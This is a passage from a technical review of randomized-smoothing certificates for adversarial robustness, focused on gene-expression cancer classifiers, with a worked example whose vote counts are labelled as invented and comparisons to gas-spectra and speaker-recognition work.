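The largest gains, 10.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 on ImageNet, came from adding a diffusion denoiser, but the proof doesn't cover them. The theorem requires each classifier to depend only on its own half. In these experiments, Xia and colleagues recombined the noisy halves before denoising, so a change to one half can affect the votes on the other. They argue that such changes have little influence on the denoiser, but they don't prove it.

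Splitting also doesn't change how the upper limit of Wu and colleagues scales with d. It raises the limit by a factor of √2, from about 5σ to 7σ for Gaussian noise.

### Projecting onto the directions in which data vary

Earlier researchers had found that networks were harder to fool if PCA or a similar method first reduced the number of input features, but they had no guarantee of robustness. In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) combine this reduction with smoothing by projecting each input onto a few directions and smoothing in that smaller space. An adversary can then no longer exploit directions in which the data hardly vary.

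For a linear projection such as PCA, the certificate carries back to the original inputs. Let the columns of U be k perpendicular directions of length 1, so that the projected input is Uᵀx. Projection never lengthens a change:

‖Uᵀδ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

An l2 radius R in the projected space is also valid for the gene values. A change perpendicular to all k projection directions has no effect, however large it is, so the certified region is a cylinder that extends without limit in the other d − k directions, rather than a ball. Xia and colleagues describe the benefit of projected smoothing as a larger guaranteed volume.

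Adding noise to fewer coordinates does not by itself increase the radius. If the noise is added before the projection, the projected noise Uᵀε is independent Gaussian noise with the same σ in each of the k directions, so the vote shares are the same as when the noise is added afterward. Reducing the data to 69 features shortens the noise vector from 71 to about 4, but the part removed never affected the classifier. The l2 radius grows only if the classifier stops giving weight to useless directions, as in the example with 19,900 uninformative genes.

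Rescaling the outputs of the projection changes the radius. Many analysts divide each PCA feature by its standard deviation. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.2, this makes changes in that direction five times longer, so a radius of 1 in the rescaled space may guarantee a radius of only 0.2 for the gene values.

PCA also assumes that the directions with the most variation are the ones that separate the classes. It does not use the labels, so it can keep a large technical difference between laboratories and discard the few genes that identify a rare cancer.

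## What an l2 ball means in gene-expression data

A certified radius has the same units as the values that receive the noise. On log-expression, one unit is a doubling of TPM+1, so a radius of 1 allows any of these changes, up to the edge of the ball:

| Genes that change | Change per gene in log2(TPM+1) | Rise in each gene's TPM+1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.316 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 7% |
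| 1,000 | 0.032 | 2.2% |
| 20,000 | 0.0071 | 0.5% |

The 1 added in log2(TPM+1) matters mainly for weakly expressed genes. On this scale, a rise from 0 to 1 TPM is a change of 1, the same as a rise from 100 to 201 TPM, although the first may come from a handful of stray reads. Switching a silent gene on to 100 TPM is a change of log2(101), or about 6.7, so a radius of 1 doesn't cover it.

Small changes shared by many genes also add up to a large l2 distance. TPM values add up to a million, so if a few very active genes fall from 20% of that total to 12%, all the others rise by 10%. This adds log2(1.1), or 0.1375, to the log-expression of each well-expressed gene. Over 20,000 such genes, the l2 distance is 0.1375 × √20,000, or about 19, which is far outside a ball of radius 1, even if none of those genes changed its activity.

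### Counts, log-expression and standardized values

Many analysts standardize each gene, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation sᵢ in the training data. A ball of radius R in standardized values contains the log-expression changes δ for which

Σᵢ (δᵢ / sᵢ)² < R²

In log-expression, this region is an ellipsoid that extends R·sᵢ along the axis of gene i. The table shows how far a single gene can rise on each scale within a radius of 1. The example is the gene from the background section with 1,000 reads and 37.04 TPM.

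| Values that receive the noise | Limit for the gene at 37.04 TPM | Limit for a silent gene |
|---|---|---|
| Read counts | 1,001 reads | 1 read |
| TPM | 38.0 TPM | 1 TPM |
| log2(TPM+1) | 75.1 TPM | 1 TPM |
| Standardized log-expression, sᵢ = 0.5 | 52.8 TPM | 0.4 TPM |
| Standardized log-expression, sᵢ = 2 | 151 TPM | 3 TPM |

A radius of 1 on raw counts is almost useless, because sequencing a sample 1% more deeply adds about 10 reads to a gene that has 1,000. On log-expression, equal proportional changes are about the same distance for all well-expressed genes. With standardized values, the ball allows larger changes in genes that vary more between tumours, whether they vary by cancer type or by laboratory.

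As with rescaled PCA features, the smallest sᵢ limits the l2 radius in the original units. A single gene with sᵢ = 0.05 reduces a radius of 1 to 0.05, although the ellipsoid still allows much larger changes to other genes. Two studies that both report a radius of 1 may certify very different changes in expression if they scale their data differently.

### Gaussian noise and real variation

Randomized smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every gene, independently. Real RNA-seq variation looks different. If a laboratory sequences the same prepared RNA again, each gene's read count varies roughly like a Poisson variable, whose variance equals its mean. For a gene with q reads, this gives log-expression a standard deviation of about

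TPM / ((TPM + 1) · √q · ln 2)

| Reads | TPM | Standard deviation of log-expression | Ratio of σ = 0.5 to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 4 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 0.11 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 0.044 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 370 | 0.014 | 35 |

Smoothing noise with σ = 0.5 is much larger than the counting noise in each of these genes, but counting noise combined across genes usually moves a sample outside the certified ball. If counting noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 per gene, two sequencing runs of the same RNA differ by an l2 distance of about 0.05 × √2 × √20,000, or 10, across 20,000 genes.

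Counting noise is nearly independent from gene to gene, so the two runs differ by only about 0.07 along any one direction fixed in advance. That difference would barely affect the linear classifier in the previous section, whose boundary was 5 away. The certificate doesn't cover a second run, but a laboratory can check directly whether its classifier gives both runs the same answer.

Variation that genes share is more dangerous. If one biopsy contains more immune cells than another, the expression of hundreds of genes rises together. A rise of 0.5 in each of 300 genes has a length of 8.7, and it can point directly toward another class. Batch effects, the technical differences between laboratories or sequencing runs, can shift every gene. An average shift of 0.2 over 20,000 genes has a length of 28. All the samples in a batch move in roughly the same direction, so a shift toward another class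 can cause many errors at once.

Gaussian noise also produces impossible inputs. Half of the noisy copies of a silent gene have negative log-expression, which would require a negative TPM. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, had the same problem with packet counts and clipped noisy values to their allowed range. The certificate stays valid because the clipping is treated as part of the base classifier. The certified ball still contains combinations of values that never occur in practice, which Li points out makes the certificate conservative but not wrong.

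### Who could change a profile

Measurement error and differences in processing aren't designed to fool a classifier, though a new version of the reference catalogue or alignment software can change thousands of values at once. A worst-case guarantee is therefore stricter than necessary for changes that fit inside the ball, and it doesn't cover larger ones.

Someone who deliberately tampers with an expression file can usually edit any value in it. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi (2024) point out in *FIMBA* that most genomics datasets have open licences and that anyone can download, alter and re-upload them. If a developer trains on an altered copy, the classifier f itself changes. A smoothing certificate does not protect against this because it covers only changes to the input.

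The norm limits an attacker who wants to change a photograph invisibly, but an attacker who changes gene values has to evade other checks, such as range limits, clustering plots and comparison with the original file.

### Attacks on expression classifiers

In *Adversarial training improves model interpretability in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, an early study of robustness in single-cell data, Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023) used attacks that change every gene's expression value. They simulated 2,700 cells of nine types, with 1,200 genes each, and trained a neural network that reached 98.2% accuracy. Their simplest attack changes each value by a fixed amount in whichever direction most increases the network's error. They chose an amount between 1 and 1.2 because it reduced accuracy without disturbing the clusters on a two-dimensional map of the cells. Accuracy fell to as low as 30%, and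 training on attacked cells brought it back to almost 100%.

Changing the expression of all 1,200 genes by between 1 and 1.2 each produces a change with an l2 length of 35 to 42. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label, certifying a length of 35 would take σ of about 9. A change that looks small on a map of the cells can therefore be far too large to certify. The recovered accuracy is also empirical rather than certified.

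FIMBA needs no access to a model's gradients. It ranks the genes by their influence on the prediction, finds a similar sample that the model misclassifies, and moves the most influential genes towards that sample's values. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi tested it on two tree ensembles and three neural networks. One task was to separate cancer from normal tissue in 18,673 samples, and the other was to detect COVID-19 in 50,000 lung cells. Changing any single gene did little damage, but the damage increased sharply when the attack changed more than about 400 genes.

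They report how many genes changed but not the l2 length of the change, and they scaled each gene to run from −1 to 1. Their random comparison attack draws new values uniformly from that range, so changing 400 genes gives a length of about 11.5 or more. The main attack changes values less erratically. If it moved each of 400 genes by 0.1, or 5% of the range, the length would be 2.

The broadest test so far is a software package for attacking single-cell classifiers. Fievet, Broséus and colleagues (2025), in *adverSCarial*, applied it to five classifiers:

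- scType, which looks for known marker genes
- CHETAH, which sorts cells through a hierarchy of types
- scAnnotatR, a support vector machine
- scRF, a random forest
- scMLP, a neural network

The four datasets contained blood cells, breast cancer metastases from a lymph node and from a liver, and fetal kidney cells.

In the single-gene attack, the program alters one gene in every cell of a cluster and checks whether the cluster's label changes. Testing 20,000 genes one by one would take 55 hours, so it alters them in 100 groups and keeps halving any group that changes the label. If only one gene changes the label, the search takes about 114 tests.

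On the blood cells, replacing a gene's values with its 1st or 99th percentile succeeded 185 times against scType, 6 times against scAnnotatR and twice against CHETAH. For instance, switching on the gene ICAM1 made scType label B cells as endothelial cells. No single-gene change succeeded against the random forest. The two percentile replacements also failed against the neural network, but inserting values far beyond anything in the dataset succeeded about 200,000 times. Fievet and colleagues recommend filtering out such values, which a simple range check would catch.

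A second attack alters as many genes as possible without changing the label. In one test, scType still labeled naive B cells correctly after the attack had switched on 99.5% of all genes. Because scType ignores most genes, a change that is very large in l2 length can leave the label the same, and an l2 ball can't represent such a region of stability.

The third attack alters genes one at a time until the cluster's label changes. Its step moves a value x by α|x| + ε, where the user sets α and ε. A cell that changes at k genes therefore moves by at least ε√k, which gives a minimum l2 length. For one type of monocyte, with α = ε = 1, the results were:

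| Classifier | Genes altered | Minimum length for a cell altered at all of them |
|---|---|---|
| scType | 4 | 2.0 |
| scAnnotatR | 9 | 3.0 |
| Random forest | 290 | 17.0 |
| Neural network | 296 | 17.2 |

Smaller steps gave changes with a shorter l2 length. With α = ε = 0.5, changing the label scAnnotatR gave to one group of T cells required altering 10 genes, for an l2 length of at least 1.6. Changing the neural network's label for the group required altering 151 genes, for an l2 length of at least 6.1.

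All four changes in the table are longer than 1.91, the limit for σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes. Of the examples given here, only the 10-gene change might fit within that limit. The comparison is rough because Fievet and colleagues normalized and scaled their data differently, so one unit in their data isn't a doubling of TPM+1. They also didn't look for the shortest successful change, so shorter ones may exist, and a certificate would help rule those out.

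scType assigns one label to each cluster, so a cell's label depends on the other cells in the cluster, and a certificate for a single cell doesn't apply. A certificate would have to treat the whole cluster as its input. If an attack moves each of 139 cells by an l2 distance of 1.6, the l2 length of the combined change is 1.6 × √139, or about 19.

### Discrete noise for a few altered genes

An l0 certificate limits the number of changed values but not the size of each change, so it suits single-gene attacks better than an l2 certificate does. On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues used discrete noise, which replaces values at random, to certify 53.8% of images against any change to one colour value, compared with 37.2% for Gaussian noise. For changes to seven values, the figures were 17.6% and 13.8%.

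Gaussian noise does this well only because pixel values run from 0 to 1, so changing r of them moves the input by an l2 distance of at most √r. A gene's log-expression can run from 0 to 10 or more. Changing one gene from 0 to 10 moves the input by a distance of 10, which is larger than any usual Gaussian certified radius.

To use discrete noise, a laboratory would first have to sort expression values into a fixed set of levels. The resulting certificate would be weak against tiny changes that many genes share. If each level is one log unit wide and all 20,000 genes rise by 0.0071, about 140 of them move into the next level. This change has an l2 length of only about 1, but a certificate for up to seven altered genes would not cover it.

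The certificate can also be quite conservative. Lee and colleagues checked every possible two-pixel change to black-and-white images of digits and found that 92.6% of the images were classified correctly under all of them. The certificate guaranteed this for only 77.4%.

### A noise level for each gene

Smoothing standardized values with noise σ is the same as adding noise with standard deviation σsᵢ to the log-expression of gene i. Hong and Hong (2022), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, proved that when each coordinate has its own noise level σᵢ, the certified l2 radius is

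R = min(σᵢ) · Φ⁻¹(pA)

The gene with the least noise sets this radius, so the radius leaves out most of the certified region. For two genes with noise levels of 0.25 and 1.0 and a vote share of 0.9, the l2 radius is 0.32, but the certified region is an ellipse that extends 0.32 along the first gene's axis and 1.28 along the second's. The ellipse has the same area as the circle of radius 0.64 that noise of σ = 0.5 on both genes would certify.

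*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) compares certificates by the volume of the region they cover, and calls one certificate superior to another if its region contains the other's. Volume is hard to interpret for 20,000 genes, since lengthening every axis of the region by 1% multiplies the volume by about 10⁸⁶. The geometric mean of the axis lengths gives the same information in units that are easier to read.

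Both papers choose the noise levels separately for each input, which can break the guarantee, as it does when σ varies between inputs. For expression data, a simple way to avoid this is to set each gene's noise level from the training data and use it for every input.

### Noise in the directions that matter

Li's network study adds noise only to features an attacker controls. In one dataset, these were 14 of the 25 features, including packet sizes and port numbers. The usual formula then gives a radius for changes to those 14 features, but the certificate doesn't cover changes to the other 11.

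In the main result, restricting the noise to the 14 features gave a certified accuracy of 76%, compared with 4% for noise in every feature. But the classifier had trained only on noise in those 14 features, which put the comparison method at a disadvantage. When Li trained a separate classifier on noise in every feature, that method reached 57%. On a second dataset it reached 99%, compared with 82% for the restricted noise. Randomly chosen sets of features did about as well as the attacker-controlled ones, averaging 72% over six comparisons against 70% for the attacker-controlled sets. The evidence that restricting the noise improves accuracy is therefore weak, and the main reason to do it is to match the certificate to the changes that can happen.

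The proof also works for directions that combine many genes, which would help with the 10% rescaling. Suppose the noise shifts every gene by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.071, or about 5%. The noise along this shared direction then has a standard deviation of 0.071 × √20,000, or 10. A vote share of 0.99 certifies a shared shift of length 10 × 2.33 = 23, more than the 19 needed. A vote share of 0.99 is plausible because a classifier should easily tolerate a 5% rescaling.

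A guarantee that covers only a shared shift is too narrow, but noise along the shared direction can be combined with ordinary noise of σ = 0.5 in all other directions. If the vote share is still 0.99, the certified region is an ellipsoid that reaches 23 in the shared direction and 1.16 in every other. This region covers a shared shift of 19 combined with changes in other directions of length up to 0.64. A laboratory could treat its known batch directions in the same way if it fixes them in advance.

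### Expression combined with mutations or clinical data

Some classifiers combine expression with discrete information, such as whether a tumour has a particular mutation. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that certifying the two parts separately isn't enough. Each certificate assumes that the other part stays the same.

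Suppose the winning class has a vote share of 0.9, with σ = 0.5 for expression and noise that flips a yes-or-no mutation entry a quarter of the time. The least share that the class can keep is:

| Change to the input | Least possible vote share |
|---|---|
| Mutation entry changes | 0.70 |
| Expression changes by 0.5 | 0.61 |
| Both change | 0.42 |

Either change alone leaves the class with a majority, but both together may not. The hybrid method ranks combinations of mutation entry and expression by how much more likely they are under the changed input than under the original. It then finds the worst base classifier, as in the proof for Gaussian noise. In this example, it certifies an expression radius of 0.64 if the mutation entry is fixed and 0.34 if that entry may also change.

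Delattre and colleagues tested this on census records with a linear classifier that predicts income. When no categorical entries could change, they certified more than 30% of records at an l2 radius of 1.9, but when two could change, they certified none beyond a radius of 0.75.

### Whether a certificate makes a classifier secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may amount to "security theater", mainly because a certificate does not show that the input is unaltered. An attacker who has already moved a lung tumour sample into the classifier's breast region can get a certificate for "breast". Certificates can also help attackers by showing them where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

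They also object that an l2 certificate may not fit the attacker's actual limits, and that a radius of 2 means little unless we know how many other samples lie within that distance. In expression data there will usually be none. If two tumours of the same type differ only by independent variation with a standard deviation of 1 per gene, they are about 200 apart.

A defender of norm-ball certificates can reply that the guarantee also covers alterations made before certification. Suppose a laboratory receives a profile x′, which may be an altered copy of x, and certifies it to radius R. If the alteration had an l2 norm below R, then x lies inside the ball around x′, and g gives both the same answer, so the alteration didn't affect the result even if nobody detects it. Cullen and colleagues accept that the answer stays constant when the attacker is known to stay within the certified radius,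 though it can still be wrong.

The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone knows a limit on the size of the change. Someone who can edit an expression file can change it by any amount, and a digital signature on the file protects against that far better than smoothing does. For a change of software or laboratory protocol, a laboratory can measure the limit by processing the same samples both ways, then compare the l2 lengths of the differences with its certified radii. A radius of 1 would be useful if the differences had length 0.5, but if they had length 10, the laboratory would need to correct the data or add noise along the directions in which the differences occur.

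## Certifying an RNA-seq classifier, step by step

No published study appears to report randomized-smoothing certificates for RNA-seq data, so this section uses an illustrative example. The cohort, data splits and ordinary accuracies are real and come from Chowdhury and Kamal. The vote counts and certified accuracies are invented and are labeled as such wherever they appear.

### Two tasks and a locked test set

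One task is to identify a tumour's cancer type. The other is to sort breast tumours into the five subtypes that the PAM50 test defines by the activity of 50 genes: luminal A, luminal B, basal-like, HER2-enriched and normal-like.

| | Cancer type | Breast cancer subtype |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 33 | 5 |
| Tumours | 10,469 | 981 |
| Development set | 8,374 | 797 |
| Locked test set | 2,095 | 184 |
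| Largest class | breast cancer, 1,095 | luminal A, 499 |
| Smallest class | bile duct cancer, 35 | normal-like, 36 |

Chowdhury and Kamal held out 20% of the patients for testing and used each test set only after fixing every setting. They kept one tumour per patient. In a cohort with several samples per patient, all of a patient's samples have to go on the same side of the split, or the model can score well by recognizing patients from the training set.

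### Which classifier to smooth

*Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection* (Chowdhury and Kamal, 2026), a follow-up on the same cohort, compared several classifiers of cancer type, each using 1,000 selected genes. On the test set, logistic regression had a balanced accuracy of 0.943 and a neural network with 256 hidden units had 0.936. A stacked ensemble of five models reached 0.949, but its lead over logistic regression was within sampling error.

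A laboratory that wants a certified classifier for this task should therefore start with logistic regression, because a formula gives its exact radius without sampling. If the model works on standardized values, dividing each weight by its gene's standard deviation gives the weights for log-expression. Smoothing is for models without such a formula, such as the network or the ensemble. The example uses the network, and a real study should compare the network's certified accuracy with that of logistic regression.

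### From training data to a noise level

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Lock away 20% of the patients, with each class in proportion.
2. Divide the other patients into five groups. Train on four groups and validate on the fifth, and repeat until each group has served for validation.
3. Within each training set, select the genes and calculate the mean and standard deviation for scaling them. Then freeze these choices.
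4. Add Gaussian noise to the log-expression values, before the scaling, and train the network on fresh noisy copies in every pass through the data.
5. Repeat this for several values of σ and certify the validation tumours. Keep the σ with the best certified accuracy at a radius chosen in advance.
6. Select the genes and train the network again on all the development patients with that σ, then freeze everything.
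7. Open the test set, run CERTIFY once on each tumour, and report certified accuracy by radius and by class, along with the abstentions.

For step 3, Chowdhury and Kamal first kept genes with a TPM above 1 in at least 20 training tumours, which left about 48,000 of 60,660. They narrowed these to 3,000 candidates, mainly by how strongly expression differed between classes. Boruta then ranked the candidates by how often each was more useful to a random forest than the most useful of a set of shuffled genes. Including the test tumours in gene selection would leave each certificate valid, because the frozen pipeline is a fixed function. But the certified accuracy would be too high, because the test labels would have influenced which genes were selected.

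The number of genes also needs to be chosen again. With 100 genes instead of 1,000, logistic regression still had a balanced accuracy of 0.921. The certified radius could fall more than the accuracy, because dropping informative genes can bring a tumour closer to the decision boundary. The validation tumours can be used to measure this fall.

The example keeps only the 19,962 protein-coding genes as possible inputs because many of the non-coding genes that Chowdhury and Kamal's method selects were missing from an outside cohort.

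Adding the noise to log-expression gives a radius in doublings of TPM+1, but dividing each gene by its standard deviation can then amplify the noise. If σ is 0.5 and a gene's standard deviation across the training tumours is only 0.1, the scaled noise has a standard deviation of 5, which would swamp the network's other inputs. Calculating the gene's standard deviation from noisy copies of the training data avoids this. It is then √(0.1² + 0.5²), or about 0.51, and the scaled noise has a standard deviation of about 1.

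The target radius in step 5 should come from outside the model, for example from the differences between two measurements of the same samples. The score should be the average of the classes' certified accuracies, so that 1,095 breast cancers don't outweigh 35 bile duct cancers. One of the validation groups has only five bile duct cancers, so it makes sense to pool all five groups' results before comparing noise levels. A thousand votes per tumour are enough at this stage. Testing three noise levels on all 8,374 development tumours takes about 25 million votes, about as many as certifying 251 tumours with 100,000 votes each.

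### A lung tumour, from votes to gene units

Suppose the chosen σ is 0.5 and the first test tumour is a lung adenocarcinoma. In these invented counts, the first 100 votes make lung adenocarcinoma the candidate. The 100,000 new votes are:

| Class | Votes (invented) |
|---|---|
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 97,700 |
| Lung squamous cell carcinoma | 1,900 |
| All other types | 400 |

With α = 0.001, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the vote share is 0.9755. The certified radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9755) = 0.5 × 1.969 ≈ 0.98.

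The smoothed classifier therefore returns "lung adenocarcinoma" for every profile whose 1,000 selected genes lie within an l2 distance of 0.98 from this tumour's log-expression values. For example:

- A selected gene at 60 TPM could rise to 119 TPM or fall to 30 TPM if no other selected gene changed.
- TPM+1 could rise by 2% in all 1,000 selected genes at once, which is a change of length 0.90.
- A rise of 10% in all of them has a length of 4.3, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

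The other 18,962 log-expression values can change by any amount without affecting the prediction, because the network never uses them. The same isn't true of the raw read counts, because extra reads from an unselected gene lower the TPM of the selected genes.

With α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most about two among the 2,095 test tumours and 0.2 among the 184 tumours in the subtype task.

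### A rectal tumour that ends in abstention

Colon and rectal adenocarcinomas are nearly indistinguishable at the molecular level, and they caused many of the errors in the follow-up study. Suppose the votes for a rectal tumour come out like this:

| Class | Votes (invented) |
|---|---|
| Rectal adenocarcinoma | 49,200 |
| Colon adenocarcinoma | 46,800 |
| All other types | 4,000 |

The lower bound for the rectal class is 0.487, which is below one half, so CERTIFY abstains. More votes are unlikely to help, because the true share is probably also below one half.

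If the laboratory bounded the runner-up's share separately, as Delattre and colleagues do, it could certify "rectal adenocarcinoma", but only to a radius of 0.008, because the two leading classes are so close.

A broader label helps far more. Colon and rectal cancers together have 96,000 votes, which gives a lower bound of 0.958 and a radius of 0.86 for the label "colorectal". This certificate is valid because relabelling the network's output gives another base classifier. The laboratory has to define such groups before it sees the votes, as Chowdhury and Kamal did with seven groups of similar cancers for another purpose. If it certifies both the exact type and the group, each certificate should get a failure probability of α/2, which would leave the radius for "colorectal" at 0.86.

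An abstention counts as a failure in certified accuracy at every radius. Reporting abstentions separately from wrong answers is still useful, because a doctor can order another test after an abstention but may act on a wrong answer.

### The cost of 100,000 votes

A network with 20,000 inputs, 256 hidden units and 33 outputs needs about 5.13 million multiplications per noisy copy:

20,000 × 256 + 256 × 33 ≈ 5.13 million

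Classifying 100,000 copies takes about a trillion operations, including additions. A graphics card that sustains 10 trillion operations per second takes 0.1 seconds, and a processor that sustains 100 billion takes 10 seconds. The program also has to draw two billion random numbers, which takes another 20 seconds on a processor that produces 100 million per second. At 30 seconds per tumour, the 2,095 test tumours would take about 17 hours without a graphics card.

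If the network uses only 1,000 genes, the program needs to generate noise only for those genes, since noise in the others can't affect the votes. This cuts the running time about 20-fold, to under an hour for the whole test set.

There is an even faster way for networks whose first layer is linear. Let W be the matrix of first-layer weights, with the scaling included. The first layer turns the noisy input into

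W(x + ε) = Wx + Wε

Wε is a Gaussian vector with 256 coordinates and covariance σ²WWᵀ, so the program can draw it directly instead of drawing noise for every gene. Even with 20,000 genes, this takes 256 random numbers and about 74,000 multiplications per copy. The votes have exactly the same distribution either way. This method fails if the pipeline does something non-linear before the first layer, such as replacing negative log-expression values with zero.

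Computation is therefore a much smaller obstacle here than for large image classifiers. A laboratory that expects deliberate tampering must also protect the source of the noise that smoothing depends on. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) examines attacks through the pseudorandom number generator, the program that produces the noise.

### Few patients in each class

More votes make the radius of each tumour more precise, but they can't make up for a small number of patients. Suppose 138 of the 184 tumours in the subtype test get the right answer with a radius of at least 0.5. The subtype sizes in this table are real and the certified counts are invented:

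| Subtype | Test tumours | Right and certified at 0.5 (invented) | Certified accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminal A | 80 | 66 | 83% | 72–90% |
| Luminal B | 42 | 24 | 57% | 41–72% |
| Basal-like | 42 | 38 | 90% | 77–97% |
| HER2-enriched | 13 | 8 | 62% | 32–86% |
| Normal-like | 7 | 2 | 29% | 4–71% |
| All | 184 | 138 | 75% | 68–81% |

The average over the five subtypes is 64%, well below the overall 75%, because the small classes do worse. Seven normal-like tumours are hardly enough to distinguish a classifier that fails on this subtype from a fairly good one. Real results without noise show the same problem. Depending on the gene set and classifier, Chowdhury and Kamal labelled between two and six of these seven tumours correctly (29% to 86%).

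A comparison of two noise levels or training methods should therefore use the same tumours and count those certified with only one of them. Even then, a difference of a few percentage points on 184 tumours may be due to chance.

In the subtype task, the PAM50 test calculates the reference labels from the expression of 50 genes, so a change in their expression can change the label the test would assign. If a tumour is near the border between two subtypes, a classifier that gives the same answer throughout a large ball around it may disagree with the test in part of that ball.

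### Why rare classes abstain more

Noise training can make a rare class lose ground to a common one even when the two are well separated. Take a direction in which the centres of two classes lie a distance D apart, and ignore the variation within each class. If one class has r times as many training patients as the other, the most accurate classifier for the noisy data moves its boundary towards the rare class by

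σ² ln(r) / D

The development set has 419 luminal A tumours and 29 normal-like ones, so r is 14.4 and ln(r) is 2.67. If D were 2, equal class sizes would put the boundary at a distance of 1 from each centre. The actual class sizes would give:

| σ | Shift of the boundary | Distance from the rare class's centre to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 1.33 | none, since the centre is on the wrong side |

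For tumours close to the shifted boundary, the votes from noisy copies are split almost evenly, so the classifier often abstains. Giving each class the same total weight in training removes the shift and the extra distance the common class had gained from it. Chowdhury and Kamal used such weights for their logistic regression.

Equal weights don't make up for having only 29 normal-like tumours. Adding noise to these tumours produces any number of training examples, but all are centred on the same 29 expression profiles, so the network still learns little about how normal-like tumours differ from one another.

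### Shifts between hospitals

Certificates can also be misleading when cancer type is correlated with the institution that supplied the sample. TCGA gives each contributing institution a separate code for each study, and in the development set, each of the 672 codes is linked to only one cancer type. A classifier can therefore get the right answer by recognizing technical traces of where a sample came from.

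Smoothing does not expose this. If the samples from one institution are shifted far from the others, the network can detect the shift even under heavy noise, and the certified radius will be large. The certificate would be valid, but the classifier could fail on tumours of the same type from a new hospital.

In their follow-up, Chowdhury and Kamal tested for such an effect by keeping all tumours with the same code in the same validation group and repeating the gene selection each time. The balanced accuracy of logistic regression fell from 0.947 to 0.920. Nearly all of the drop came from two cancers:

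| Cancer | Share recognized, random groups | Share recognized, new institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Rectal adenocarcinoma | 68% | 33% |
| Colon adenocarcinoma | 85% | 58% |

A lack of training data may explain part of the fall for rectal cancer, since a single code supplied 44% of the development tumours of that type. When these two cancers and a leukaemia that came from only one site were excluded, balanced accuracy fell by only 0.008. A certification study should group its validation tumours in the same way and report certified accuracy for new institutions.

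An outside cohort is a stronger test. Chowdhury and Kamal trained a 50-gene subtype classifier on TCGA and applied it to 3,273 breast tumours from SCAN-B, a Swedish project. Its balanced accuracy was 0.855 overall, 0.915 for tumours measured on one model of sequencing machine and 0.849 for those measured on another. With a cohort of this size, the 95% confidence interval for a certified accuracy of 75% would extend about 1.5 percentage points either way, compared with more than six for 184 tumours.

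The transfer method would need one change before certification. Chowdhury and Kamal standardized each gene using its mean and standard deviation across the SCAN-B tumours, so each tumour's scaled values depended slightly on all the others. A laboratory would have to calculate the means and standard deviations from a reference set of SCAN-B tumours, keep them fixed, and certify only tumours outside that set.

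### Certificates for gas spectra

Researchers have already applied smoothing to other measurements that aren't images. Sy (2025), in *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection in Complex Environments*, used it to identify 12 organic gases. Each input is a spectrum of 229 values recording how much radiation the gas absorbs at different frequencies. Spectral lines widen as pressure rises, so the same gas has different spectra at different pressures.

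The network had very little training data, as a classifier of rare cancers would. Sy trained it on one simulated spectrum per gas, all at the same pressure, and made 1,000 altered copies of each by widening the lines, shifting the baseline and adding noise. The test set had 591 simulated spectra at various pressures and 36 measured ones. Voting over altered copies of each test spectrum raised accuracy on the simulated spectra from 81.7% to 99%. Sy reports in the text that errors on the measured spectra fell from 18 to 1, but the percentages in the results table don't match these counts.

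The gain in accuracy is larger than expected, since Gaussian smoothing usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The gain probably occurs because widening the lines of a test spectrum makes it look more like the altered copies the network trained on.

The certificates used 1,000 votes and 99.9% confidence, and Sy gives certified accuracy only as curves. They show the usual trade-off in the choice of σ. Two details make the radii uncertain:

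- The printed formula multiplies Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) by σ², but the correct factor is σ/2. If the program used the printed version, the radii are too large for σ above 0.5 and too small for σ below 0.5.
- The votes came from copies with widened lines and shifted baselines as well as noise, but the theorem that Sy cites covers only Gaussian noise.

The second problem can be solved, because the radius theorem still holds if the last alteration to every copy is Gaussian noise with the same σ and no earlier alteration can increase the l2 distance between two inputs. An RNA-seq study could therefore include random batch shifts in the vote, provided it draws them independently of the input. *Robust one-shot spectroscopic multi-component gas mixture detection via randomized smoothing* extends smoothing to mixtures of gases.

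### Certificates for speaker recognition

Speech recordings are closer to expression profiles in length. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, 2024) certifies systems that identify a speaker from a three-second clip of 48,000 values. Each system converts the clip into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers, and picks the enrolled speaker whose stored embedding is closest, so it can add new speakers without retraining.

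Their method averages the embeddings of the noisy copies instead of counting votes. Let g be this average, and let c₁ and c₂ be the closest and second-closest stored embeddings, each with length 1. The certified radius is

σΦ⁻¹( ½ + g·(c₁ − c₂) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖₂) )

This formula limits the radius even for a perfect match. If g equals c₁ and the second speaker's embedding is perpendicular to it, the value in brackets is 0.854 and the radius is 1.05σ. Ordinary smoothing would certify 3.81σ if the vote of 100,000 copies were unanimous. This is consistent with their finding that ordinary smoothing did better when they treated the task as normal classification.

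The settings of the two applications differ widely:

| | Gas spectra (Sy) | Speech (Korzh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Values per input | 229 | 48,000 |
| Classes | 12 | 1,118 enrolled speakers |
| Noise level σ | several | 0.01 by default |
| Noisy copies per input | 1,000 | up to 100,000 |
| Stated α | 0.001 | 0.001 for each confidence interval |

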